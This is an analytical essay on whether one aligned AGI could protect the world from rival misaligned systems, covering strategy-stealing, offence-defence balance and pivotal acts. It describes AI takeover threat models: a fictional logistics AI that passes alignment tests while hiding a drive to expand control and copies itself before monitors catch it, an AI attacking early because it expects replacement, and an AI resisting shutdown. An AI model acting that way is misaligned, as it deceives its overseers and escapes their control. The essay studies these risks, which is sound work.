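# Is one aligned AGI enough? API release, deployment to governments, and the theory of change each needs

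## What it would take for one aligned AGI to be enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) defines it as AI that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reserve the term for systems much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work.

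AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them. Most of their work concerns one system at a time, in which a developer trains a model, tests it and looks for unwanted behaviour. Even if this work succeeds and a developer builds an AGI that does what its operators intend, other developers can still build one that does not. If a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, having an aligned AGI prevents that catastrophe only if somebody uses it to stop or contain the misaligned ones.

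*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) sorts definitions of "aligned" into three clusters. Minimal definitions require a system to act as a particular person or organisation intends, maximal definitions require morally good outcomes, and hazard-focused definitions require only that the system avoid certain dangerous failures. Below, "aligned" means *intent-aligned* unless the text says otherwise. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operators want, so it fits the minimal cluster. A *value-aligned* system pursues what is good for people in general, even where its operators want something else. A *misaligned* system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject.

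In an *API release*, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, so the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw the service. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

A *theory of change* is an account of how an action would lead, step by step, to a desired outcome, including the assumption each step depends on. Anyone who proposes selling an aligned AGI to the public as a safety measure needs to explain who would buy it, what the buyers would do with it, and why that would stop a misaligned system in somebody else's data centre.

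### One system's property, everybody's safety

Safety from misaligned AGI depends on every developer capable of building AGI, not only on whether one system is aligned. Little research addresses this gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, the rarest theme in the review. Roughly one paper in seven covered the related theme of racing. Those papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, but they disagree about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

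Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that combining aligned agents does not guarantee an aligned group. The paper cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the cited experiments shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that present safety training does not reliably carry over from an agent to a group. The case of rival developers is in one way simpler, because the second developer's system may never have been aligned.

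*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry. Its main results cover one AGI facing one unified human authority, where Δ is the AGI's net incentive to seize power. If Δ < 0, the AGI does better by avoiding confrontation. The paper conjectures that with several AGIs, securing Δ < 0 for one of them may not be enough, because a single agent with Δ ≥ 0 leaves no equilibrium without some conflict. This has not been proven, and an aligned system might win the conflict or deter the attempt to seize power. Strategies for using a first AGI rely on that possibility.

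All of this assumes that AGI arrives as one system with one owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that AGI may instead first emerge as a patchwork of agents that divide tasks and pass them to one another, so that the general intelligence belongs to the collective. In that case, no developer could test the whole system, certify its alignment or decide what to do with it. It makes sense to start with the single-developer case because the strategies require a decision-maker, but that case is also the more convenient one.

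### Shah, Leahy and three conditions

In December 2022 Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, held a written discussion to find out why Leahy was so much more pessimistic. Leahy put the chance that advanced AI gets out of control and disempowers humanity at 90%. Shah thought it less likely than not. Their moderator, Akash Wasil, asked Shah what made a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and then offered his own reading of Shah's position as three conditions:

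1. Developers manage to align a system somewhat more intelligent than most people. Wasil used an IQ of 150 as a placeholder.
2. That system has sufficient incentive to make sure that future AGIs are aligned.
3. It is also capable enough to do so.

Shah said yes, and added that much of the work was in aligning the system in the first place. The rest of the conversation was about that step. Leahy expected sudden gains in capability that would outrun human supervision. Shah expected at least a year between systems that pursue goals as coherently as humans do and a system that could take over the world. In the success story he sketched, trained teams with better tools would use that time to catch the model's misbehaviour and train it away. Leahy objected that this came close to saying that if people develop the tools to solve alignment, they will solve it. He estimated that only about 200 people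 were working on the problem.

Incentive and capability got much less attention, though both conditions look harder to meet once other developers are considered. An intent-aligned system works on making later AGIs safe only if its operators ask it to, so the incentive condition is really a condition on the operators. The capability condition is ambiguous because "future AGIs" can mean two things. Shah had chosen to discuss a story in which an AI designs its own more intelligent successors. In that story, "future AGIs" are mostly the first system's descendants, and making them safe is a matter of design skill. If the term also includes the model that another company trains next year, design skill is not enough, because the first system needs influence over a project whose owners have not asked for its help.

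Wasil did raise the case of another developer. He named the first system Alice and guessed at two points on which Shah and Leahy might disagree. Perhaps nobody would align Alice, because of racing and a weak safety culture. Or perhaps developers would align her, but she could not make more intelligent systems that shared her goals. Somebody would eventually create Bob, a system not aligned with human values. Because Bob would not be under Alice's restrictions, he could create smarter systems more easily, and those systems would destroy humanity.

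Neither Shah nor Leahy responded to the example of Bob. Shah answered a side point about whether he had been assuming a good safety culture. Leahy said that he did not mainly expect there to be an Alice, and that the safety-consciousness of the actors was a separate and longer discussion. In the example, Alice comes first but still loses, because caution slows the development of each new generation of Alice but not of Bob. Whatever lead time she had (the period between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it) shrinks as the two lines develop. But Alice's operators in this story only use her to try to build a better Alice. They do not use her to find and repair the weaknesses that Bob would exploit, to persuade Bob's developers to wait, or to help a government notice that Bob is coming.

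The discussion barely covers selling access and doesn't cover governments. The only mention of an API was Leahy's remark that the logs of the API for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, might contain any number of terrible, repeatable failures that no human had had time to find. Shah suggested having other AI systems rate which outputs needed human attention, but Leahy thought this only moved the problem to the supervising system, which somebody would still have to trust. Both were talking about a developer checking its own model, but a developer that sold access to an AGI and had to monitor its customers would also have too much usage for people to review. One reader's comment came close to discussing policy. The reader hoped that near-misses short of extinction would frighten the leading laboratories into taking precautions, and expected an adequate response from society to include bureaucratic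 controls on reckless experiments.

### A simple model of the other projects

A little arithmetic shows how much has to go right. Suppose the first AGI is aligned and causes no catastrophe itself. Let *n* be the number of other projects that will reach AGI. Let *q* be the chance that a given project builds a system that would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and *s* the chance that somebody does stop such a system, before or after its release. One project then causes a catastrophe with probability q(1 − s) and causes none with probability 1 − q(1 − s). If the projects are independent of one another, the chance that all of them pass without catastrophe is

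(1 − q(1 − s))^n

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities.

| n | q | s | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 90% |

If ten other projects each have a 10% chance of producing a catastrophic system and there is no defence, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 50%. A defence that stops 90% of dangerous systems raises that chance to 90%, and one that stops about 99% raises it to 99%. The expected number of unstopped catastrophic systems is n × q × (1 − s), where n is the number of other projects, q is the risk from each and s is the share of dangerous systems the defence stops. When this number is well below one,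 it is also close to the chance of catastrophe. It is one with no defence and has to fall to about 0.01 for 99% safety. Improving a single factor could be enough, but so could moderate progress on all three. For example, five projects, a 2% risk from each and a defence that works 90% of the time also give 99%.

The rows with a hundred projects matter because *n* will probably grow. Guest and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the most powerful systems cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, which kept the number of developers small, but that better hardware and algorithms would probably lower the cost of any given level of capability. A defence that is adequate against ten projects can be badly inadequate against a hundred, so a strategy that only holds *s* constant becomes less adequate over time unless something also limits who can build AGI.

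Independence is a strong assumption, because developers copy one another's methods and systems built from the same components may share weaknesses. If ten projects shared one flaw, so that either all ten systems were catastrophic or none was, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with no defence would be 90% instead of 35%. But in the other 10% of cases, there would be ten dangerous systems at once, and the defender might have the same flaw. Interaction between projects mostly lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A developer that fears losing a race may cut its testing short, which raises *q*. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* raises the possibility that one misaligned AGI might confront humans early to get ahead of another, and that AGIs might cooperate. Either could weaken the defences that *s* represents.

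The model also sets the first system's own risk at zero, which is optimistic. Großmann points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that a system able to copy itself can spread a single failure widely. An AGI running as very many copies would have to be aligned to a standard that no test on a finite set of cases can certify.

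Still, the formula can be used to test strategies for the first aligned AGI. Any such strategy has to lower *n*, lower *q* or raise *s*, and its advocates should be able to say which. Licences for large computing clusters, or better protection against theft of model weights, would lower *n*. Sharing a working alignment method could lower *q*, and so could a regulator with the power to block a risky deployment. Using AI to repair software flaws before attackers find them would raise *s*. Some actions would have opposing effects. Publishing the weights of an aligned AGI would give every defender a copy, but it would also give every reckless or hostile group an AGI to retrain as it pleased.

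### Enough for what?

So far "enough" has meant enough to prevent catastrophe from other people's misaligned AGI. It could also mean enough for things to go well overall, which is much harder. A world could be free of misaligned AGI because one small group controls the only AGI and uses it to control everyone else. Or people could gradually lose their influence as AI systems take over the work that gave it to them.

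Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe four ways alignment work can increase large-scale risk. They call such work extremely valuable and expect that governments and others can mitigate all four problems. But in each case, success in aligning one system can make matters worse elsewhere, and some of the problems change *n* and *q* as well as the wider outcome.

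The *relative progress problem* arises when alignment work speeds up capabilities more than it improves safeguards. An aligned system is more useful, so it earns more money, which the developer can spend on training a more capable successor. It also attracts competitors' attention. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned sharply towards AI products. Useful systems also help directly with AI research. Guest and colleagues had the systems of 2023 in mind, but the extreme case is an AGI that can do AI research as well as skilled humans. If its owner sells that ability without limits, the customers may include the projects the owner hoped to keep behind, and *n* would then rise sooner.

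The *dangerous valley problem* arises because a catastrophe would harm the developer less than it would harm society as a whole. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so that deployment is worthwhile for it whenever the risk is below 10%. Society would gain 20 and lose 10,000, so deployment is worthwhile for society only when the risk is below 0.2%. The valley is the range between 0.2% and 10%, where the developer wants to deploy the system but it is still too dangerous for society. At a risk of 15%, a self-interested developer doesn't deploy the system, so it poses little danger. If alignment work lowers the risk to 5%, the developer deploys it, and society then faces a 5% chance of catastrophe.

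This affects whether giving other developers the method that aligned the first AGI would lower *q*. A method that works completely takes them across the valley, but one that works only partly can raise *q* by making cautious developers willing to deploy. Guest and colleagues look to governance to close the gap. For example, a licensing body might weigh the risk as society would, and limits on computing power would leave fewer actors able to enter the valley on their own.

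Their *false sense of security problem* makes the valley harder to see. A system can look aligned when it isn't, and a technique that works on present models may fail on more capable ones. If officials take the first aligned AGI as proof that alignment is solved, they may drop precautions against the next developer's system. One recommended remedy is to keep the ability to correct a deployment after release. An API release allows this because the developer can restrict or withdraw a model that proves more dangerous than it seemed, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

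Guest and colleagues use "principal" for the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows. The *bad principal problem* is that if the principal means harm, better alignment makes the harm easier to carry out. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses aligned AI for mass surveillance. By contrast, when a system is aligned with a developer who does not want it to help build weapons, better alignment makes it more likely to refuse a customer who asks. It therefore matters who can change the principal. Guest and colleagues report that in 2023, anyone who held the weights of a large language model could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers. In practice, releasing the weights lets every holder become the principal.

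Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung extend this point to a tradeoff. Misaligned AGI risks an AI takeover, while aligned AGI makes catastrophic misuse by humans more feasible, because a would-be dictator needs a system that reliably follows a long plan. An AGI aligned with a group of people may ignore the interests of everyone outside it, so they consider expanding the group to include every being whose interests count morally. This would require a value-aligned system rather than an intent-aligned one. They accept that this works conceptually but doubt that it solves much in practice, because the techniques that align a system with everyone's interests can also align it with one person's, and they are available both to the designers and to anyone else who obtains the weights.

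## Aligned systems in the majority: Christiano's strategy-stealing argument and the problem of defence

An aligned AGI would not have to stop every misaligned one if aligned systems could outcompete them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known argument that they could. Suppose that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and that humans, with the help of aligned AI, control the other 99%. Split the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AI does, each of the hundred competitors should expect to end up with about 1% of the influence over the long-run future, leaving the humans together with about 99%.

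In this scenario, the misaligned AI survives as a minor competitor. A high *s* in the model of *n*, *q* and *s* would therefore come from aligned systems outnumbering it rather than from anyone catching it.

The argument depends on Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart that brings them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money in the bank is flexible, unlike a factory that can make only paperclips. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. A misaligned AI with a fixed goal doesn't need it, so the assumption holds only if humans lose little by keeping their options open.

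The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory that, in some symmetric games, the player who moves second has no guaranteed way to win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any harmless opening move and then use the same strategy, but both players can't win. "Stealing" a strategy means using a plan that was equally open to the opponent.

Christiano thought the strategy-stealing assumption was most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and spend the profits on different goals. Some strategies work by helping others who share one's values, and a majority can copy these from a minority but not the reverse. He was less sure about contests with unusual rules, such as a parliament whose procedures favour one set of values.

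The argument also assumes that the 99% majority is already in place. One reader found it hard to see how the world would get there, because if developers fail at alignment, misaligned systems will probably take most of the resources. The assumption fits a world in which most developers succeed at alignment and a few fail or have malicious aims. A single aligned AGI in one company's data centre doesn't create that world, because its owner would first have to spread its benefits across most of the economy.

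### Taylor's symmetry result

Christiano took the core of the argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action Aᵢ and then receives a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ), where X stands for facts about the world that the players don't know. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players swaps their shares and changes nothing else.

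Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. This holds whatever X turns out to be, provided the coalition knows the other side's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the other players choose their actions.

In the proof, the majority divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and any members left over do as they like. Each group independently draws its actions from the minority's policy. Counting the minority, k groups of equal size now follow the same policy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so the minority expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest. If the majority has 99% of the players, k is 100 and the majority expects a share of at least 99%.

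The guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players qualifies only for k = 2, which guarantees it half. One commenter noted that this guarantee can't be raised, because in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds can't get more than half. A modest majority can therefore end up with less than its proportional share even when all the assumptions hold.

Taylor also showed why minorities can't have a similar guarantee. In one symmetric game, players choose among k actions, and those who pick the most popular one split everything. A majority can agree on a randomly chosen action, and each outsider then has a 1/k chance of matching it. With 100 actions, the outsiders together would get at most 1% of the total on average.

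The main theorem does not require the majority to be better organised than the minority. Its members need to share a source of randomness only within groups of the minority's size. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the majority does have to know what the minority is doing in enough detail to imitate it. Taylor pointed out that the majority can't copy the minority's actions literally, because the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has. It would have to copy the minority's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how to do that.

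The theorem lends limited support to Christiano's broader assumption, because it covers a single round in which everyone moves at once from equivalent positions. Real competitors move at different times, hide what they are doing and start from different positions.

### Where Christiano expects the assumption to fail

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment the most important. If every highly intelligent AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. If developers have solved alignment, this failure is removed but the other ten remain.

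Some of an aligned AI's disadvantages arise because it depends on living people. It has to keep them alive, because they want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. A misaligned AI can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on, although it may itself depend on vulnerable machinery. Christiano thought that humans could go into storage for later revival if they had to, but that most would hate a world where this was necessary.

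An opponent could also change what people want instead of killing them. If an AI's instructions amount to "do whatever Paul wants", manipulating Paul redirects the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but they may not be willing to accept those limits. Some ideologies may be easier to spread than others, in which case their supporters can use persuasion in a way that people with more complicated values can't. Christiano ranked manipulation above physical fragility because it matters even before AI becomes powerful.

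Threats raise a related problem. Suppose 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, a strategy the X-agents can't copy. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this was but could imagine it being a big deal. Agents who don't mind the world's destruction can also use productive technologies that carry a risk of extinction. He worried less about this because it seemed to him much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

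Humans may also organise less well than their opponents. AIs whose goals are easy to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and act as one, while people who want flexible influence have to work out how to govern their gains jointly. Christiano thought people already had acceptable solutions to this problem. Institutions can also develop aims of their own. If large organisations work best when they pursue short-term metrics, society may end up serving those metrics, though Christiano considered institutions weaker, for now, than the people in them. He thought the most obvious way strategy-stealing had failed in the past was through values changing between generations, since a sixteenth-century noble had little hope of making his preferences last. He was inclined to accept such changes, except where something like genetic engineering made future people's values alien to ours.

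People also spend resources on things other than the distant future. If the misaligned AI has 1% of resources and invests all of it in future influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the contest is 1 against 9.9, and the AI's expected share rises to about 9%. Christiano called this a one-time advantage that a majority might recover by taxing savers. The remaining item on the list concerns civilisations inside simulations. He found this too strange to draw conclusions from and gave it little thought.

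Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the exceptions. He also doubted that a human majority would have to rely on it, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Several readers found his list of exceptions so persuasive that they decided the assumption is mostly false. An exception that raises the AI's share from 1% to 9% only calls for a correction to the argument, but one that lets the 1% kill the 99% would overturn it.

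### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two items on the list, thought the list left out a more basic problem. Christiano's approach to alignment relies on AI that serves its users' short-term preferences and stays *corrigible*, meaning that it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or switch it off. Users pursue their real goals less well than an ideal strategist would, and an AI that defers to them will carry out their mistakes. A misaligned AI plans directly for its own goal with superhuman skill and can exploit those mistakes.

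People often fail to understand a subtle strategy, and so they can't copy it. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The human player may know that the machine keeps taking better positions, but knowing this doesn't help unless the player hands every decision to another machine that plays directly to win. The player is then no longer directing the game.

Christiano replied that Dai had taken "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant something closer to "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it", or even "acquire influence that I can use later", than to "start a car company". He also meant *preferences on reflection*, which he equated with what the user actually wants, rather than the preferences a user would state when asked. If a user would agree, after considering the argument, that rivals are gathering more useful resources, an AI serving that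 user's preferences on reflection would gather those resources too. It could use whatever reasoning had led the rivals to their plan, so it wouldn't have to watch and imitate them.

Dai suspected that the term referred to narrow preferences when supporting the claim that the AI was safe, and to much broader ones when supporting the claim that it could compete. The exchange also revealed a conflict with the original meaning of corrigibility. If an AI believes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when the user tries to switch it off. Christiano agreed that satisfying somebody's preferences on reflection differs from being corrigible, and suggested that developers might enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard.

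Christiano's reply to the objection that an aligned AI must plan as badly as its user is to give the AI more discretion. The user then has fewer ways to check whether the AI is using that discretion well. Intent alignment covers both a system that waits for instructions and one that acts on a theory of what its operators would say if they were wiser. Only the second clearly keeps up with a misaligned rival, and operators would need much stronger evidence before trusting it.

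### A share of influence is not survival

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption held exactly, it would only give humans a large *expected* share of influence. If one of the hundred groups takes everything and each is equally likely to win, humans still expect 99% of the influence, because 99 of the groups are human. But 99 groups lose everything whoever wins, and the misaligned AI has a 1% chance of taking everything.

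In Taylor's proof, the majority protects its share by having each of its groups adopt the minority's policy. If that policy is to kill all rivals, 99 human groups must each try to kill all the others. Humanity keeps its expected share only in the sense that the survivors will probably be human.

Critics of Christiano's argument have also objected that timing matters, since copying an opponent's decision to shoot first brings no benefit once the opponent has fired. Defenders answered that strategy-stealing requires only that an equally good strategy be available from the start, not that moves be copied after they are seen. That is correct, but here the equally good strategy is to strike first, and the majority can't strike an AI that it doesn't know exists. One critic guessed that with present technology a hostile group with a quarter of one percent of the world's resources would have a high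 chance of winning, because a small group can hide from a large one and needs only one attack that nobody survives.

The argument therefore depends mostly on Christiano's fallback, that a majority can stop a minority directly. This works only if stopping an attack is feasible and the majority has the resources to do it.

### Why good AGIs might fail to defend the world

Steven Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios, powerful good AGIs aligned with their operators would still not be enough to protect the world from bad ones.

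One reason is that attack may take fewer resources than defence. Security scholars call this relation the *offence-defence balance*. The Course Correct, a blog, defines it as the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what preventing it costs the defender, so a ratio of 3:1 favours defence. If the ratio is low enough, a defender with far more resources can still lose.

Byrnes also argued that good AGIs may lack resources, and that people may not trust even a good AGI with the powers an effective defence needs, such as access to other people's computers or permission to act before a human approves. In Byrnes's view, the surest defence is to prevent bad AGIs from being built, which means interfering with projects that have not yet done any harm. Byrnes thought it unlikely that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

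otto.barten and Martin (2025) discuss the legal side of this more fully in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. An intent-aligned AI answers to people or companies who are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. A misaligned AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. A private company running a defensive AI could protect its clients' systems but might be able to do little elsewhere. An AI police force could act only on its own state's territory and only after a crime, so it would be useless against a takeover that broke no law, perhaps one achieved through persuasion. An army or a secret service could act abroad but might start a war. Governments could grant defensive AI wider powers, but those powers would themselves be a threat.

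Obeying the law has advantages too. A defensive AI can openly use money, staff and communication channels and have the cooperation of the authorities, while a fugitive system can't count on any of these. The outcome depends on whether these advantages outweigh the attacker's freedom of action, and otto.barten and Martin conclude that nobody knows whether they do.

Byrnes saw three drastic options that might work where ordinary defence would not:

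- Somebody could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI.
- Friendly AGIs that are *not* corrigible could defend the world on their own judgement.
- After an AGI had caused a catastrophe, the survivors could build a defence against all AGIs on a massive scale.

He considered all of them unlikely. Safe AGIs that are powerful enough would be hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. Making the defenders non-corrigible settles Dai's dilemma by giving up human correction. That would require value alignment, because the operators could no longer step in if the system's idea of a good outcome differed from their own.

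### Two cases with the same majority

Even with a 99% majority, the defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. otto.barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem", although it follows almost directly from what the words mean. It is useful as a warning about layered defence. Several imperfect layers can together stop an attack that has to pass through all of them, but they do not help against an attack that bypasses them, as a pathogen bypasses even excellent software security.

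Suppose the misaligned AI has 1 unit of resources and can put all of it into any one of four kinds of attack, each of which would end human control if it succeeded. Humans have 99 units and must prepare for all four, because they don't know which one the AI will choose. The figures below are illustrative.

| Kind of attack | Cost of preventing it, first case | Cost of preventing it, second case |
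|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 2 |
| Mass persuasion | 3 | 3 |
| Physical infrastructure | 1 | 1 |
| Engineered pathogen | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 206 | 10 |

In the first case, humans can block the other three attacks with 6 of their 99 units of resources. Defending against pathogens takes 200 units, more than humans have in total, so the AI releases a pathogen and wins. Humans lose even though they hold 99% of the resources, which gives them the advantage in every other domain.

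In the second case, suppose that vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection have made it possible to stop a pathogen with only 4 units of resources. The full defence now takes 10 units, about a tenth of what humans own, so the majority can defend itself and use the rest for other things. The misaligned AI has no decisive attack available and has to compete for resources, and Christiano's argument does apply to that competition. If both sides reinvest at the same rate and their resources double every year, after ten years the AI has 1,024 units and humans have 101,376, which is still 99% of the total.

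The size of the misaligned minority also matters. If the resources needed for defence grow in proportion to the attacker's resources, humans in the second case can fully protect themselves until the misaligned AI holds about 9% of the total. In the first case, the limit is just under half a percent. A simple majority of aligned systems may therefore not be enough, because the share they need depends on the most dangerous attack available and may be well above 99%.

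Nobody has reliable values for the table. otto.barten and Martin roughly assess that attackers are strongly ahead in biology today and moderately ahead in cybersecurity. For information and physical attacks, they consider the balance unclear or dependent on circumstances. They call these estimates speculative, and they wrote part of the post with AI help. Their assessment is still a reason to take the first case seriously, since biology is also where one successful attack could do the most damage. Seth Herd, commenting on their post, considered nuclear weapons the biggest risk. These weapons already exist, so an attacker might not have to pay to build anything.

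### Defensive acceleration

The two cases differ in how hard one kind of defence is, and a group of technologists wants to deliberately make such defences easier. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. As The Course Correct presents the case, societies usually make technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong. They can't do this with a technology whose first serious failure might be catastrophic, and such failures are hard to forecast. But they can develop protective technology sooner. If everyone has access to vaccines and treatments, a pandemic becomes harder to cause. If security professionals have the best AI tools, they can repair weaknesses before attackers use them, a strategy that AI developers put into practice in 2026. Protections like these may also deter attackers who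 expect to fail.

Supporters also have reasons to doubt that attackers usually have the advantage. In 2009 Richard Bejtlich, a cybersecurity specialist, reversed the familiar saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. He argued that an intruder has to avoid leaving any sign that somebody might notice, and that bigger operations leave more signs. David Bianco, who works in the same field, similarly argues that when an attack has many steps, the defender may need to catch only one.

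Detection can also deter. Suppose an attacker gains G from a hidden attack that succeeds and loses L if defenders detect it, which happens with probability *d*. Attacking pays only if

(1 − d)G > dL

If an attacker gains G = 10 from an undetected attack and loses L = 90 from a detected one, a detection chance just above 10% makes the attack a bad bet, even though most attempts would still succeed. Defenders can therefore deter attacks without being able to stop all of them, as long as they detect enough and respond harshly.

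A fictional case from otto.barten and Martin shows the kind of attack this defence suits. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests while hiding a drive to expand its control. It copies itself into other systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. Network monitoring detects odd traffic, a separate monitor detects the AI's unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the system before it can go further. The defence succeeds because the attack takes time and leaves traces.

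A misaligned AI may not be deterred. Deterrence assumes that the attacker has something to lose and that somebody will survive to punish it. An AI that expects its developer to replace it may have nothing to lose, in which case L in the formula is zero and any chance of success makes the attack worthwhile. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk and is cited by otto.barten and Martin, has similarly observed that a model that expects a successor within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all. Such an early attack would probably be weaker than one by a patient AI, which helps the defenders, but the threat of punishment would not prevent it.

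Herd thinks defensive measures of the kind Buterin favours would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent weapons and strategies beyond human reach. He considers them a stopgap that might provide months or years of extra time. That could still be valuable if people use the time to agree on limits or build something safer.

The Course Correct makes a different criticism, which applies even if defensive technology works as intended. Making defence easier in one conflict does not make it dominant overall, because the offence-defence balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what. In the essay's main example, an invader needs three times the defender's resources to take half of a mountainous country, but the ratio falls to 1:1 if the invader wants the whole country. For AI, this means that evidence about preventing data theft may be of little use in judging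 whether a takeover can be prevented.

Each pair of rivals also has two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose the balance is 3:1 when the first country attacks and 1:6 when the second does. The essay multiplies these to get a *compound* balance of 1:2, which favours attack. Both countries then do relatively better by attacking than by defending, even though the 3:1 balance strongly favours defence.

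The first country now builds walls along its borders, which improves its ratio as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. A third country has a secret stock of biological weapons that it has never used, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. If the compound balance with this country becomes 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so a purely defensive project has left the whole system favouring attack. According to the essay, nobody has settled how to combine balances across conflicts. The example shows that calling a technology defensive doesn't establish that it makes the world safer, but since the countries are invented, we can't tell from it how often such reversals happen.

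The essay supports some defensive acceleration, especially in biology, if people plan it carefully and pay attention to the institutions around it. It objects to relying on innovation while neglecting alliances, investigations and the ability to neutralise threats. It makes sense to assume that society will always be the defender against a lone bioterrorist. But in a confrontation with a misaligned autonomous system, the essay warns, strategic incentives might push people to attack first, and good defences at home would not ensure that the attack succeeded.

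## One developer stopping all others: the pivotal act

Byrnes's first drastic option, forcibly preventing anyone else from creating AGI, is an older idea known as a *pivotal act*. This is a single large action that ends the danger of others building misaligned AGI, at least for a long time. The proposal comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit he co-founded. In their version, the first developer to align an AGI gives it one limited task that, once completed, stops everybody else. In the model of *n*, *q* and *s*, the act cuts *n*, the number of other projects that reach AGI, to about zero.

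Yudkowsky originally defined a pivotal event more broadly, as anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, including the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. By late 2021 the term meant only the good events, because researchers kept needing a word for those. Yudkowsky also asked people not to stretch the term, since anyone looking for a grant would be tempted to argue that their own project was pivotal. He compared AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red (good) to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

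Under this definition, an act doesn't have to block rivals directly. One of his examples is an AI that simulates fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. They could do a century of alignment research in under four days, so competition would no longer force them to hurry, though they might still fail to solve the problem. Most of the debate, however, has been about acts that do block rivals.

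### The first developer's few months

Yudkowsky explained why he thought such an act was necessary in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), an online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about alignment. He said that in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI and could choose not to make it dangerously intelligent. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would make it dangerously intelligent. He concluded that somebody would have to use the first AGI to prevent this during that period. If people could prevent it without AGI, he argued, they could do so today, and he knew of no way to.

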